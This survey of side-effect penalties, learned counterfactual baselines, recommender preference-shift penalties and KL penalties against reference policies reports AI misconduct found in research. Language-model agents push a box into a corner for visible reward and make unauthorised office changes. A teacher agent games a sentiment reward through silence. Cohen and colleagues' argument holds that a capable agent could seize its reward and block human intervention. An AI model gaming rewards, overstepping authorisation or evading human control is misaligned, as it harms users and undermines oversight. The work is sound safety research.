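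"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" also tests a penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the first three tasks, where the green cells stay still unless the agent disturbs them, agents trained with this penalty caused about as few side effects as those trained with attainable utility preservation, or fewer, but earned less reward. In the fourth task, the starting state was a poor baseline because the world changes by itself, and the agent usually earned no reward and wandered around erratically.

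These tests used the same levels for training and evaluation, usually eight per run. In further tests on the first task, side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels, but even the worst penalty settings did better than no penalty. The main tests raised λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving, which is the safest response to a penalty for departing from inaction.

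### Language-model agents

Language model agents also cause side effects, and recent studies have tested several of them on the box test. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. The score that counts damage to the box was between 6.4 and 9.5 points lower than the score the models could see. Çağatan and Zhao don't emphasise this gap, but the test deducts 10 points for a box in the corner, so the models must have left the box in a bad position in most episodes.

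In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) ran the same test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pushing the box into the corner earns a visible score of 45 and a true score of 35, while the safe detour scores 43 on both. With a fixed prompt, both models mostly chose the corner. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help, and neither did letting them review their past attempts and rewards.

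Gallego then added a warning after each dangerous step, without explaining what was wrong. Within three rounds of three attempts each, both models typically learned to take the detour and wrote down a rule against pushing the box from the north. The method needs no counterfactual, but it does need a way to identify dangerous steps. When 10% or more of the safe steps also produced warnings, Claude's true score fell back to 35, the score for pushing the box into the corner.

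*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran a more realistic test, giving 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

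An inaction baseline would be easy to compute in these tasks, since the records stay the same if the agent does nothing. But a penalty for departing from that baseline would apply to the changes the user asked for as well as the unwanted ones. The benchmark instead lists the permitted changes for each task, which works when someone can write the list in advance.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to applying the older penalties to language models. They don't train the agent with a penalty but use one to choose among its possible actions. Several smaller models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a baseline action a₀:

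chosen action = the one with the highest U(a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

U is the agent's rating of the action, and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. This is attainable utility preservation with the overseers' scores in place of auxiliary goals. The strength λ rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, which keeps the long-run rate of violations close to a target the designer chooses.

They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with a different ethical question. The table gives the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

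| Rule | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The penalty removed about 40% of the violations at the loosest target without measurably reducing reward. At the strictest target, it removed about 70%, but reward fell by roughly a quarter.

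These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used as the baseline whichever available action another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged to have the fewest ethical violations. This is a safe-policy baseline. The zero in the first row is true by definition, because only violations beyond that minimum count as avoidable. The guarantee on the violation rate also assumes that the baseline action is harmless.

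Overman and Bayati list the choice of baseline as a limitation. In a separate coding test, however, four different baselines all kept violations within 1.1 percentage points of the target, partly because λ adjusts until the target is met. A poor baseline may therefore reduce reward instead of increasing violations. In MACHIAVELLI, the method also depends on a model that can already recognise a violation, whereas the original side-effect penalties were meant for damage that nobody had thought to describe.

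## Learned models of what would have happened without the agent

A designer can simulate a grid world exactly with the agent left idle, but no exact simulator exists for a real kitchen or for the users of a recommender, a program that chooses which posts or videos people see. For the kitchen and the recommender, the baseline must come from a model trained on records of past behaviour. A model that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions is called a world model.

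### What usually happens and what would have happened this time

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes prediction, which covers what could follow an action given the present, from counterfactual reasoning, which covers what would have followed in a past episode after a different decision.

Suppose an agent runs a boat's engine for a minute while a hidden current pushes the boat. Averaged over all currents, the boat ends up 50 metres away with the engine on and 10 metres away with it off. This time it ends up 65 metres away. The current was probably stronger than usual, so the boat would probably have drifted more than 10 metres with the engine off. Measuring the penalty from the 10-metre average would therefore penalize the agent for part of the current's effect.

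A model can learn average outcomes from enough suitable records. It can't learn from them what would have happened to this boat, because each record shows the outcome of only one action. The table below shows the damage in two possible worlds, with a hidden event that is A or B with equal probability.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 if the robot moves, 0 if it stays idle | 10 if the robot moves, 10 if it stays idle |
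| World 2 | 0 if the robot moves, 10 if it stays idle | 10 if the robot moves, 0 if it stays idle |

In both worlds, half of the runs end in damage of 10 whether the robot moves or stays idle, so no amount of data can show which world the robot is in. But if the robot moves and the damage is 10, the same damage would have happened anyway in World 1, while in World 2 the robot caused all of it.

How much this matters depends on the deviation measure. If the penalty is the actual damage minus the baseline damage and can be negative, it averages 0 in both worlds. A one-sided penalty, which counts only damage above the baseline, should average 0 in World 1 and 5 in World 2. If the baseline is instead set to the average idle damage of 5, the one-sided penalty averages 2.5 in both worlds, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

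*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on actual transitions can't recover individual counterfactuals, however much data or capacity it has. This limit also applies to generative models, which turn random numbers into sample outcomes. Such a model can find the random number that fits the observed outcome and reuse it with the other action, but its training only determines how often each outcome occurs under each action. Reversing the random numbers only for idle runs can therefore change the counterfactuals without changing how well the model fits the records.

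In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result for robots that handle objects. They point out that the records also do not determine how often a change of action would cause harm, even when the average effect of the change can be determined. They propose a model that applies the same inferred masses, friction and random disturbances to every possible action, but so far they have only described how they would test it.

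### Supplying the missing information

One solution, available only to designers who have a simulator, is to run it twice with the same random events and different actions. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model directly on the differences between such runs, so that anything the action doesn't affect cancels out.

Kim and colleagues also tried a method that needs no paired runs. They trained an image-generating model on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player avoids cacti and birds. The model infers the noise behind a recorded frame and then regenerates the frame with a different action. Its error in reproducing the obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model that generated the future from scratch. The game is a favourable case because the obstacles don't depend on what the player does.

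Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same records. This does no harm in their work, which uses counterfactuals only to reduce noise in training. But penalties computed from two models that fit the records equally well can favour different behaviour.

*Counterfactual World Models* instead relies on an assumption about physics. It estimates the outcome of another action as

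observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

For the boat with its engine off, this gives 65 + 10 − 50 = 25 metres. The estimate is exact if the current adds the same distance whether or not the engine runs. In the table above, the rule is right in World 1 and wrong in World 2.

With this rule, the gap between the actual outcome and the estimated baseline is 65 − 25, or 40 metres, the same as the difference between the two average predictions. The observed outcome cancels out, so an unusually strong current no longer increases the agent's penalty.

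The rule works best over short periods. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each changes the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused. Under further smoothness conditions, as the period gets shorter, the share of the disturbance's effect that the rule does not account for shrinks with the square of the period's length. No method using the same information can guarantee a faster rate.

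In four simulated systems, an ordinary predictor explained 38% to 46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and 86% to 96% when combined with the rule. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the combination explained 90% to 94%, but it needed 16 times as much training data. In 35% to 69% of events, the rule also found an action that would have reached the goal, compared with 14% to 23% for a planner given the exact simulator but not what had happened.

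The rule can fail badly when the disturbance multiplies the action's effect. Suppose boat motors deliver 90% of the commanded movement on average, but one boat has a worn motor that delivers 80%. When told to move 10 metres, that boat moves 8, although the model predicted 9. With its engine off, it would have stayed where it was, so the ordinary average prediction of 0 is exactly right. The rule instead gives 8 + 0 − 9 = −1, which means the idle boat would have moved 1 metre backwards. In two simulated systems with this kind of fault, the rule's squared error was about twice that of ignoring the outcome. Collisions can also break the rule, since a small change in a push can decide whether two objects touch.

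Even the average predictions depend on how people collected the records. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but the model has no data on the current, its estimate of the effect of steering will be mixed up with the effect of the current. The records also have to include the alternative action, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a policy that always does the same thing in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives. This is a particular problem for inaction baselines, because a working robot may rarely stand idle in the middle of a task.

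### A recommender penalised for changing its users' preferences

The fullest early test of a penalty against a learned baseline used simulated users. It appeared in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Carroll, Dragan and colleagues were concerned that a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement would have a reason to make users easier to please, so they penalised it for moving users' preferences away from what they would have been under a recommender that showed random content.

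In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. Engagement is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of content, and the user picks item x with a probability proportional to

(share of x in the slate) · exp(β · engagement with x)

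The number β sets how predictably the user chooses. The user's preferences then shift toward ones that the user expects future slates to satisfy.

Users start near 130°. Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 at 80° and to 4 at 270°. If an item that matches a user's preferences and one at right angles to them have equal shares of the slate, a user at 80° picks the matching item 2.7 times as often as the other, and a user at 270° picks it 55 times as often. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users to 270°, although most users drift the other way when shown random content. The researchers deliberately built in this incentive, so the simulation can't show how common it is on real platforms.

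### The learned baseline and the objective

The recommender has no direct data on users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their earlier slates and choices. The training data were 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long. A formula for how users choose, which the researchers assumed was known, turns each estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

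Computing the baseline takes two more steps. One network estimates a user's initial preferences from their choices. Another predicts how those preferences would have developed if the user had been shown random slates. The result reflects the user's estimated initial preferences but doesn't hold later chance events fixed, so it falls between an average prediction and a full counterfactual.

The deviation measure compares how well the chosen items suit the user's actual preferences and the baseline preferences:

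D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ the user's actual preferences and bₜ the baseline preferences. The dot stands for the engagement that an item gives someone with those preferences. Carroll and colleagues used the user's initial preferences as a second baseline. Subtracting a third of each D from total engagement leaves one third of

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + xₜ · (initial preferences) + xₜ · (preferences under random content)]

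The penalised recommender maximises this sum, which weights the three scores equally. An error e in the estimated baseline adds xₜ · e to it at each step, which wrongly rewards content in the direction of the error.

### Results with true and learned users

The table shows the scores of four recommenders trained for long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues computed every score with the true user dynamics, regardless of which version of the users the recommender had trained on.

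| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

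Without a penalty, the recommender changed users so much that its content no longer suited them as they had been before. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but reduced engagement by about 30%. An increase in the sum was expected because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it, and it isn't an independent measure of what is good for users. Training on the learned model instead of the true users lowered the sum only from 16.05 to 15.52, which is a more informative result.

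The learned model was less reliable as a judge of finished recommenders.

| Recommender | True sum | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. But they underestimated the benefit of the penalty for recommenders trained on true users, at 5.96 instead of 9.72. They also reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, ranking the one trained on the learned model higher.

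The estimate of 8.91 combines larger errors that partly cancel. The model underestimated that recommender's engagement by 1.91 and overestimated the other two scores by 1.36 and 3.14. The 3.14 error was in the score that uses the random-content baseline, which the model estimated at 2.05 when it was −1.09. An auditor relying on the model would have concluded that the content suited the preferences users would have had without the recommender's influence.

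Carroll and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed formula for choices is wrong, by giving the network incorrect values of β. Its estimates of users' preferences remained close to those from exact calculations with the true dynamics. Larger errors in β made the estimates worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a real platform could observe. The test didn't include a recommender trained with the wrong formula, so it doesn't show how much the error would affect a recommender's behaviour.

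Predicting choices well doesn't guarantee a correct baseline either. Carroll and colleagues note that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. They didn't find this to be a problem in the simulation, where an assumption about the shape of those beliefs was enough to recover good estimates.

### When the trained policy leaves the data

The training data covered the baseline unusually well. In half of the histories, 80% of the slates came from the random recommender that defined the baseline, so it supplied about 40% of all slates. Even so, the network was somewhat less accurate at estimating how users' preferences would have developed under random content than at its other tasks.

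The model's estimates were also less accurate for the two unpenalised recommenders than for the penalised ones. A likely reason is that the unpenalised recommenders moved users to preferences that were rare in the data. If so, the penalty also made the estimates more accurate by keeping users near their initial preferences.

Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the error that a learned counterfactual model introduces into their training updates. The bound grows with the square root of how much more often a situation occurs under the trained policy than in the data. If some situations become 100 times as common as they were in the data, the bound becomes ten times as large. If the policy reaches situations that never occur in the data, there is no bound.

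An agent that searches for high predicted reward can also find plans whose reward the model overestimates. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, measured this in a simulated kitchen. With the best existing model they tested, 18.4% of planning failures involved a plan with a high predicted value and a low actual one. Training a model to distinguish futures that look alike but end differently reduced this to 9.7%. The method needs outcome labels, which they took from the simulator.

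### Is a random feed the same as no recommender?

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how a person's preferences would develop if that person could consider all available content and choose freely. They approximate this with random slates, which remove the recommender's influence over what appears but still show the user only a small part of the content.

In the simulation, content was spread evenly around the circle, so a random slate favoured no direction. On a real platform, a random feed reflects what people upload, which may depend on what earlier recommenders promoted. The simulated users also had to choose an item from every slate and could not close the app.

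In an experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), a large Indian video platform showed random posts to 2 million randomly chosen users for a month, while another 6 million kept the normal feed. The users shown random posts spent 35% less time on the platform, and the most affected among them reported spending more time on other apps. Without this recommender, then, many people would spend more time using other companies' recommenders.

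The effect of random posts also depended on what users had seen before. Kalra counted posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Users who had previously seen the most of these posts saw 49% fewer in a month, down from 38, while those who had seen the fewest saw 13, up from 10. A penalty that treats the random feed as safe could therefore lead to some people seeing more of these posts than they would in their normal feed.

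### Evidence from real users

A survey after Kalra's experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and could rule out a change as small as 5 percentage points. The users had already spent time with the normal feed, so the experiment measured the effect of taking it away rather than of never having had it. The result therefore doesn't show that recommenders hardly change anyone's preferences.

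An experiment on X suggests that turning a recommender off today may not reveal the inaction baseline, which assumes that it never ran. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia, switching the other way had little effect on their views or on which accounts they followed.

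Carroll and colleagues recognised the problem, so they estimate a user's initial preferences before predicting the effect of random content. On a real platform, this would require records from before the recommender had much influence on the user. An experiment that gives new users a random feed from their first day could check such estimates on average, but it couldn't show how any one person would have turned out.

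*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes another way to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. The researchers trained automated accounts on the exact viewing histories of real people, then let the accounts follow YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts went on to watch less partisan content than the people they copied. The comparison needs no model of how people choose, but because the accounts have no preferences, it can't show whether recommendations change people's preferences.

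None of these experiments trained a recommender with a penalty. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned model of users to train recommenders, but the goal is engagement, and the paper describes the model as a useful proxy, not an oracle of human behaviour.

Testing a penalty on real people would also require deciding which preference changes are harmful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that better estimates can't settle this, because it is a dispute about values. It suggests asking people directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and having the recommender take their answers into account. That would replace the simulated baseline with a stated one, although years of Facebook's recommendations may already have influenced the answers of people who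 use it.

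## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Carroll and colleagues could only get a baseline for their recommender by modelling how users' preferences develop. In language-model training, the baseline is the reference policy, which stands in for behaviour that people would trust.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

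average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ did earlier, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference gives one time in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the reference never gives that answer, the divergence is infinite.

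The best policy under this penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the training objective. The objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, use this formula to compare two outputs:

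π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The reference sets the starting odds, and each extra β of reward multiplies them by about 2.7.

### A wrong reference acts as a spurious reward

Let π_T be the trusted policy, which is the true baseline, and π̂ the estimate that trainers use as the reference. Since log(π/π̂) equals log(π/π_T) − log(π̂/π_T), the penalty splits into two parts:

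−β · KL(π‖π̂) = −β · KL(π‖π_T) + Σ_y π(y) · β · log(π̂(y)/π_T(y))

The first part is the penalty the designer wanted. The second is a spurious reward of β · log(π̂/π_T) for each answer, which is positive where the estimate gives the answer too much probability and negative where it gives too little. This is like the bonus that a biased estimate created in the general model.

Suppose β is 0.1 and every answer to a prompt deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives one bad answer a reward of 1. That mistake multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. The trained model gives the bad answer about 2% of the time if the reference assigns it a probability of 0.000001, as the trusted policy does, and about 96% of the time if the reference assigns it a probability of 0.001.

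The spurious reward here is 0.1 · log 1,000, or 0.69. Someone who read 100 of the reference's answers would probably not see the bad one. Measuring the trained model's divergence from the reference wouldn't expose the error either, since the model is 6.4 nats from the reference but 13.0 nats from the trusted policy.

A stronger penalty helps only partly. When β is 0.2, the model gives the bad answer 13% of the time with the wrong reference and 0.015% of the time with the right one. The wrong reference keeps the bad answer's probability above 0.1% however large β is, because a very strong penalty makes the model copy the reference.

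### Errors in measuring the divergence

Training can also go wrong when the reference is right but trainers measure the divergence poorly. They usually estimate it by averaging log(π/π_ref) over a sample of the model's answers. In the example with the correct reference and β at 0.1, the true divergence is 0.19 nats, and almost all of it comes from the rare bad answer. A batch of 20 answers has a 65% chance of containing no bad answers, in which case the estimate is −0.02, even though a divergence can't be negative. If the batch contains one bad answer, the estimate is 0.48.

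Larger samples reduce this error by making the measured distance from the reference policy more precise, but they don't correct a wrong reference.

### References learned by imitation

Most reference policies learn by imitating human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that imitation tends to produce the dangerous kind of error, in which the reference gives too much probability to things people would never do.

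They start from the fact that the KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), which is large when the imitator gives little probability to things people often do, but barely rises when it gives some probability to things people never do. If the imitator takes one such action 1% of the time and otherwise matches people, this divergence is only about 0.01. If reinforcement learning then produces a model identical to the imitator, KL(model‖imitator) is zero, but KL(model‖people) is infinite because the model sometimes takes an action that people never take.

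The rest of the argument has five premises:

- In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out many actions that people would never take, because it has no records of what they do there.
- A program trained for reward gains by finding such actions and making them more likely.
- Policies that earn close to the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them. The program only has to search for whatever brings the most reward.
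- A good imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, because simpler explanations of the data start with more weight.
- Rewards are imperfect, so the policies that come closest to the maximum are often bad. In the worst case, a very capable agent could take control of its own reward and prevent people from intervening.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction. It assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, such as a particular kind of accident, and then predicts that people will pursue the maximum reward.

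If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so data from before the event can't change that ratio. Once it occurs, an agent can switch to pursuing reward from then on, with a total divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the total divergence would be about 14 nats.

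More data about people barely helps. As history accumulates, the simplest events that have never happened become more complex, which raises Δ, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. A bound on the total variation distance, for example, limits how much probability can move in total. Under that limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the reference never does.

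Solomonoff induction can't run on any real computer, so the proof doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested a language model.

### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded for each student reply according to how positive a sentiment classifier rated it. An unmodified copy of Mixtral served as the reference.

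Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary penalty of fixed strength. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then limited the agent's total divergence in each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) to either 10 or 20 nats. They built this limit into the model itself, so noise in measuring the divergence can't explain the results.

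The agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the beginning to establish the silence, and continuing the silence used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent had only moderate success in keeping the student silent.

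GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the version with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the reference. They didn't count such conversations in the training data, so the size of the reference's error is a guess.

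When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the budget, the 20-nat agent left a larger share of its replies empty, although its divergence per token was lower. A limit per token can therefore look strict and still allow a lasting change in behaviour. They advise trainers to consider the total divergence over a conversation.

The experiment supports the claim that a trained agent can find a simple behaviour that the reference rarely shows and make it the norm while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test every premise. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, so the results don't show that policies with near-maximum reward are simple in general. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious kind of imitator as the reference, but nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently.

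### References that are too sure of themselves

A learned reference can also make the opposite error of giving almost no probability to reasonable actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues found this in simulated robots that learn from a few expert demonstrations (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022).

In each state, the reference is a bell curve over actions. A neural network sets its mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to fit the expert's actions as closely as possible. Far from the demonstrations, σ₀ should be large to reflect uncertainty about what the expert would do. Instead it collapsed towards zero, making the curve narrowest in the states where the network had no data.

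If the trained policy is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.1. If σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If σ₀ falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 97 nats. The penalty then pulls the robot strongly towards an action that is little better than a guess.

To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance, σ₀². As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the size of the training updates grew enormously, and performance stalled or collapsed. At even smaller values, the numbers became too large for the computer to store, so the divergence could not be computed.

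They ran a similar test with a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. Every reference policy had the same average action, which by itself succeeded about 80% of the time. When the variance came from standard neural-network methods, including groups of networks whose disagreement measured uncertainty, the trained hand succeeded at most 20% of the time. When the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, it succeeded almost every time.

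The networks in these tests already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and it didn't solve the problem. The minimum stops the penalty from exploding, but it doesn't make the reference policy's variance higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

The Gaussian process takes longer to compute. On one task with 15,000 recorded steps, a unit of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. But it needed little data. In a simulated running task, it did as well with one demonstration as with 15.

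### Copying an estimated baseline policy

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records, uses reference policies in another way. Suppose a hospital has records of past treatments and wants a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose SPIBB, a method that copies the policy that produced the records wherever there is little data and looks for improvements only where there is plenty. With high probability, the new policy does at least about as well as the old one.

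SPIBB treats each action in a given state as having either enough data or too little. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced this binary rule with a gradual one, Soft-SPIBB, which allows smaller changes to the baseline policy where the model is more uncertain.

Both methods need the old policy, but hospital records show only which treatments doctors chose, not how likely they were to choose each one. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a treatment in 30 of the 40 recorded cases of a condition, its estimated probability is 75%. If a condition never occurs in the records, they assign every treatment the same probability.

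They prove that the guarantee survives but becomes weaker. The new policy may fall short of the old one by an additional amount of up to

(2 · R/(1 − γ)) · √((3 · S · A + 4 · log(1/δ))/(2N))

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ the discount factor, S the number of states, A the number of actions, δ a small chance of error, and N the number of recorded episodes. With 50 states, four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 16 for 2,000 episodes. No policy could earn more than 20, so the guarantee is then almost worthless. Halving the extra loss requires four times as many episodes.

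No setting of the algorithm removes this term. If one did, Simão and colleagues point out, someone with no data could pretend that a perfect policy had produced an empty dataset and expect to improve on that policy. The number of episodes matters more than the number of steps, because the steps within an episode depend on each other.

In practice the loss was much smaller than this worst case. Simão and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated helicopter, using 1,000 sets of records of each size. They estimated the baseline policy either with a neural network or by counting actions in similar states. The policy that produced the records scored 2.27.

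| Recorded steps | Baseline policy used | Score of that policy | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB runs that beat the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | True | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.99 | 99.0% |
| 3,000 | Neural estimate | 1.47 | 2.29 | 2.48 | 76.0% |
| 3,000 | Counting estimate | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 | 78.5% |
| 10,000 | True | 2.27 | 3.34 | 3.54 | 100% |
| 10,000 | Neural estimate | 1.88 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 99.6% |
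| 10,000 | Counting estimate | 1.26 | 2.75 | 3.45 | 98.0% |

With 10,000 steps of data, replacing the true baseline with an estimate lowered Soft-SPIBB's performance only slightly, even though the counting estimate performed badly on its own. With 3,000 steps, the learned policies still beat the true baseline on average, but about one in four runs did not. Even a rough baseline was far better than none. An ordinary learning algorithm without a baseline scored −0.77 on the small datasets and 0.25 on the large ones.

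In small random worlds, the estimated baseline gave slightly better average results than the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate sometimes favour a good action, which the new policy keeps. When the errors favour a bad action, the algorithm can often avoid that state. But with few records, the worst 1% of outcomes were worse than with the true baseline. These methods rely on the baseline most where data are scarce, and an estimate from the same data is also least accurate there.

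### Weak references

A reference can accurately record trustworthy behaviour and still discourage a model from giving good answers. Suppose the unusual answer in the earlier example is brilliant and deserves its reward of 1. If the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, the trained model gives it only 2% of the time, just as it would if the answer were bad, because the penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is.

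He et al. describe this problem in image generators. If two images have the same reward but the reference produces one of them much less often, the trained model also produces that one much less often. As the model improves, it also moves further from a fixed reference, until the penalty outweighs the reward and learning slows.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested weak references in four simulated tasks. In one, giving insulin to diabetes patients, the flawed reward put too much weight on saving money and the reference imitated a few expert demonstrations. The researchers measured distance from the reference in several ways, but none of the penalties was enough to produce a good policy from the flawed reward.

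They had more success using the reference for comparison. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward, shows an evaluator pairs of runs from that policy and the reference, and asks which run is better. It then lowers the reward for whatever made the worse run look good, and repeats. The resulting policies outperformed the reference in all four tasks. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a policy with random settings, which would be useless as an anchor. The method has an advantage over a penalty, though, because the evaluator's answers provide new information about the true goal. In these tests, a simulated evaluator used the true reward to answer.

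### A limit on distance but not direction

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference, but the policy can move in a harmful direction within that limit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows this for training in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts. Some accepted answers are wrong, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

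If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the divergence can't exceed

(1 − initial acceptance rate)/β

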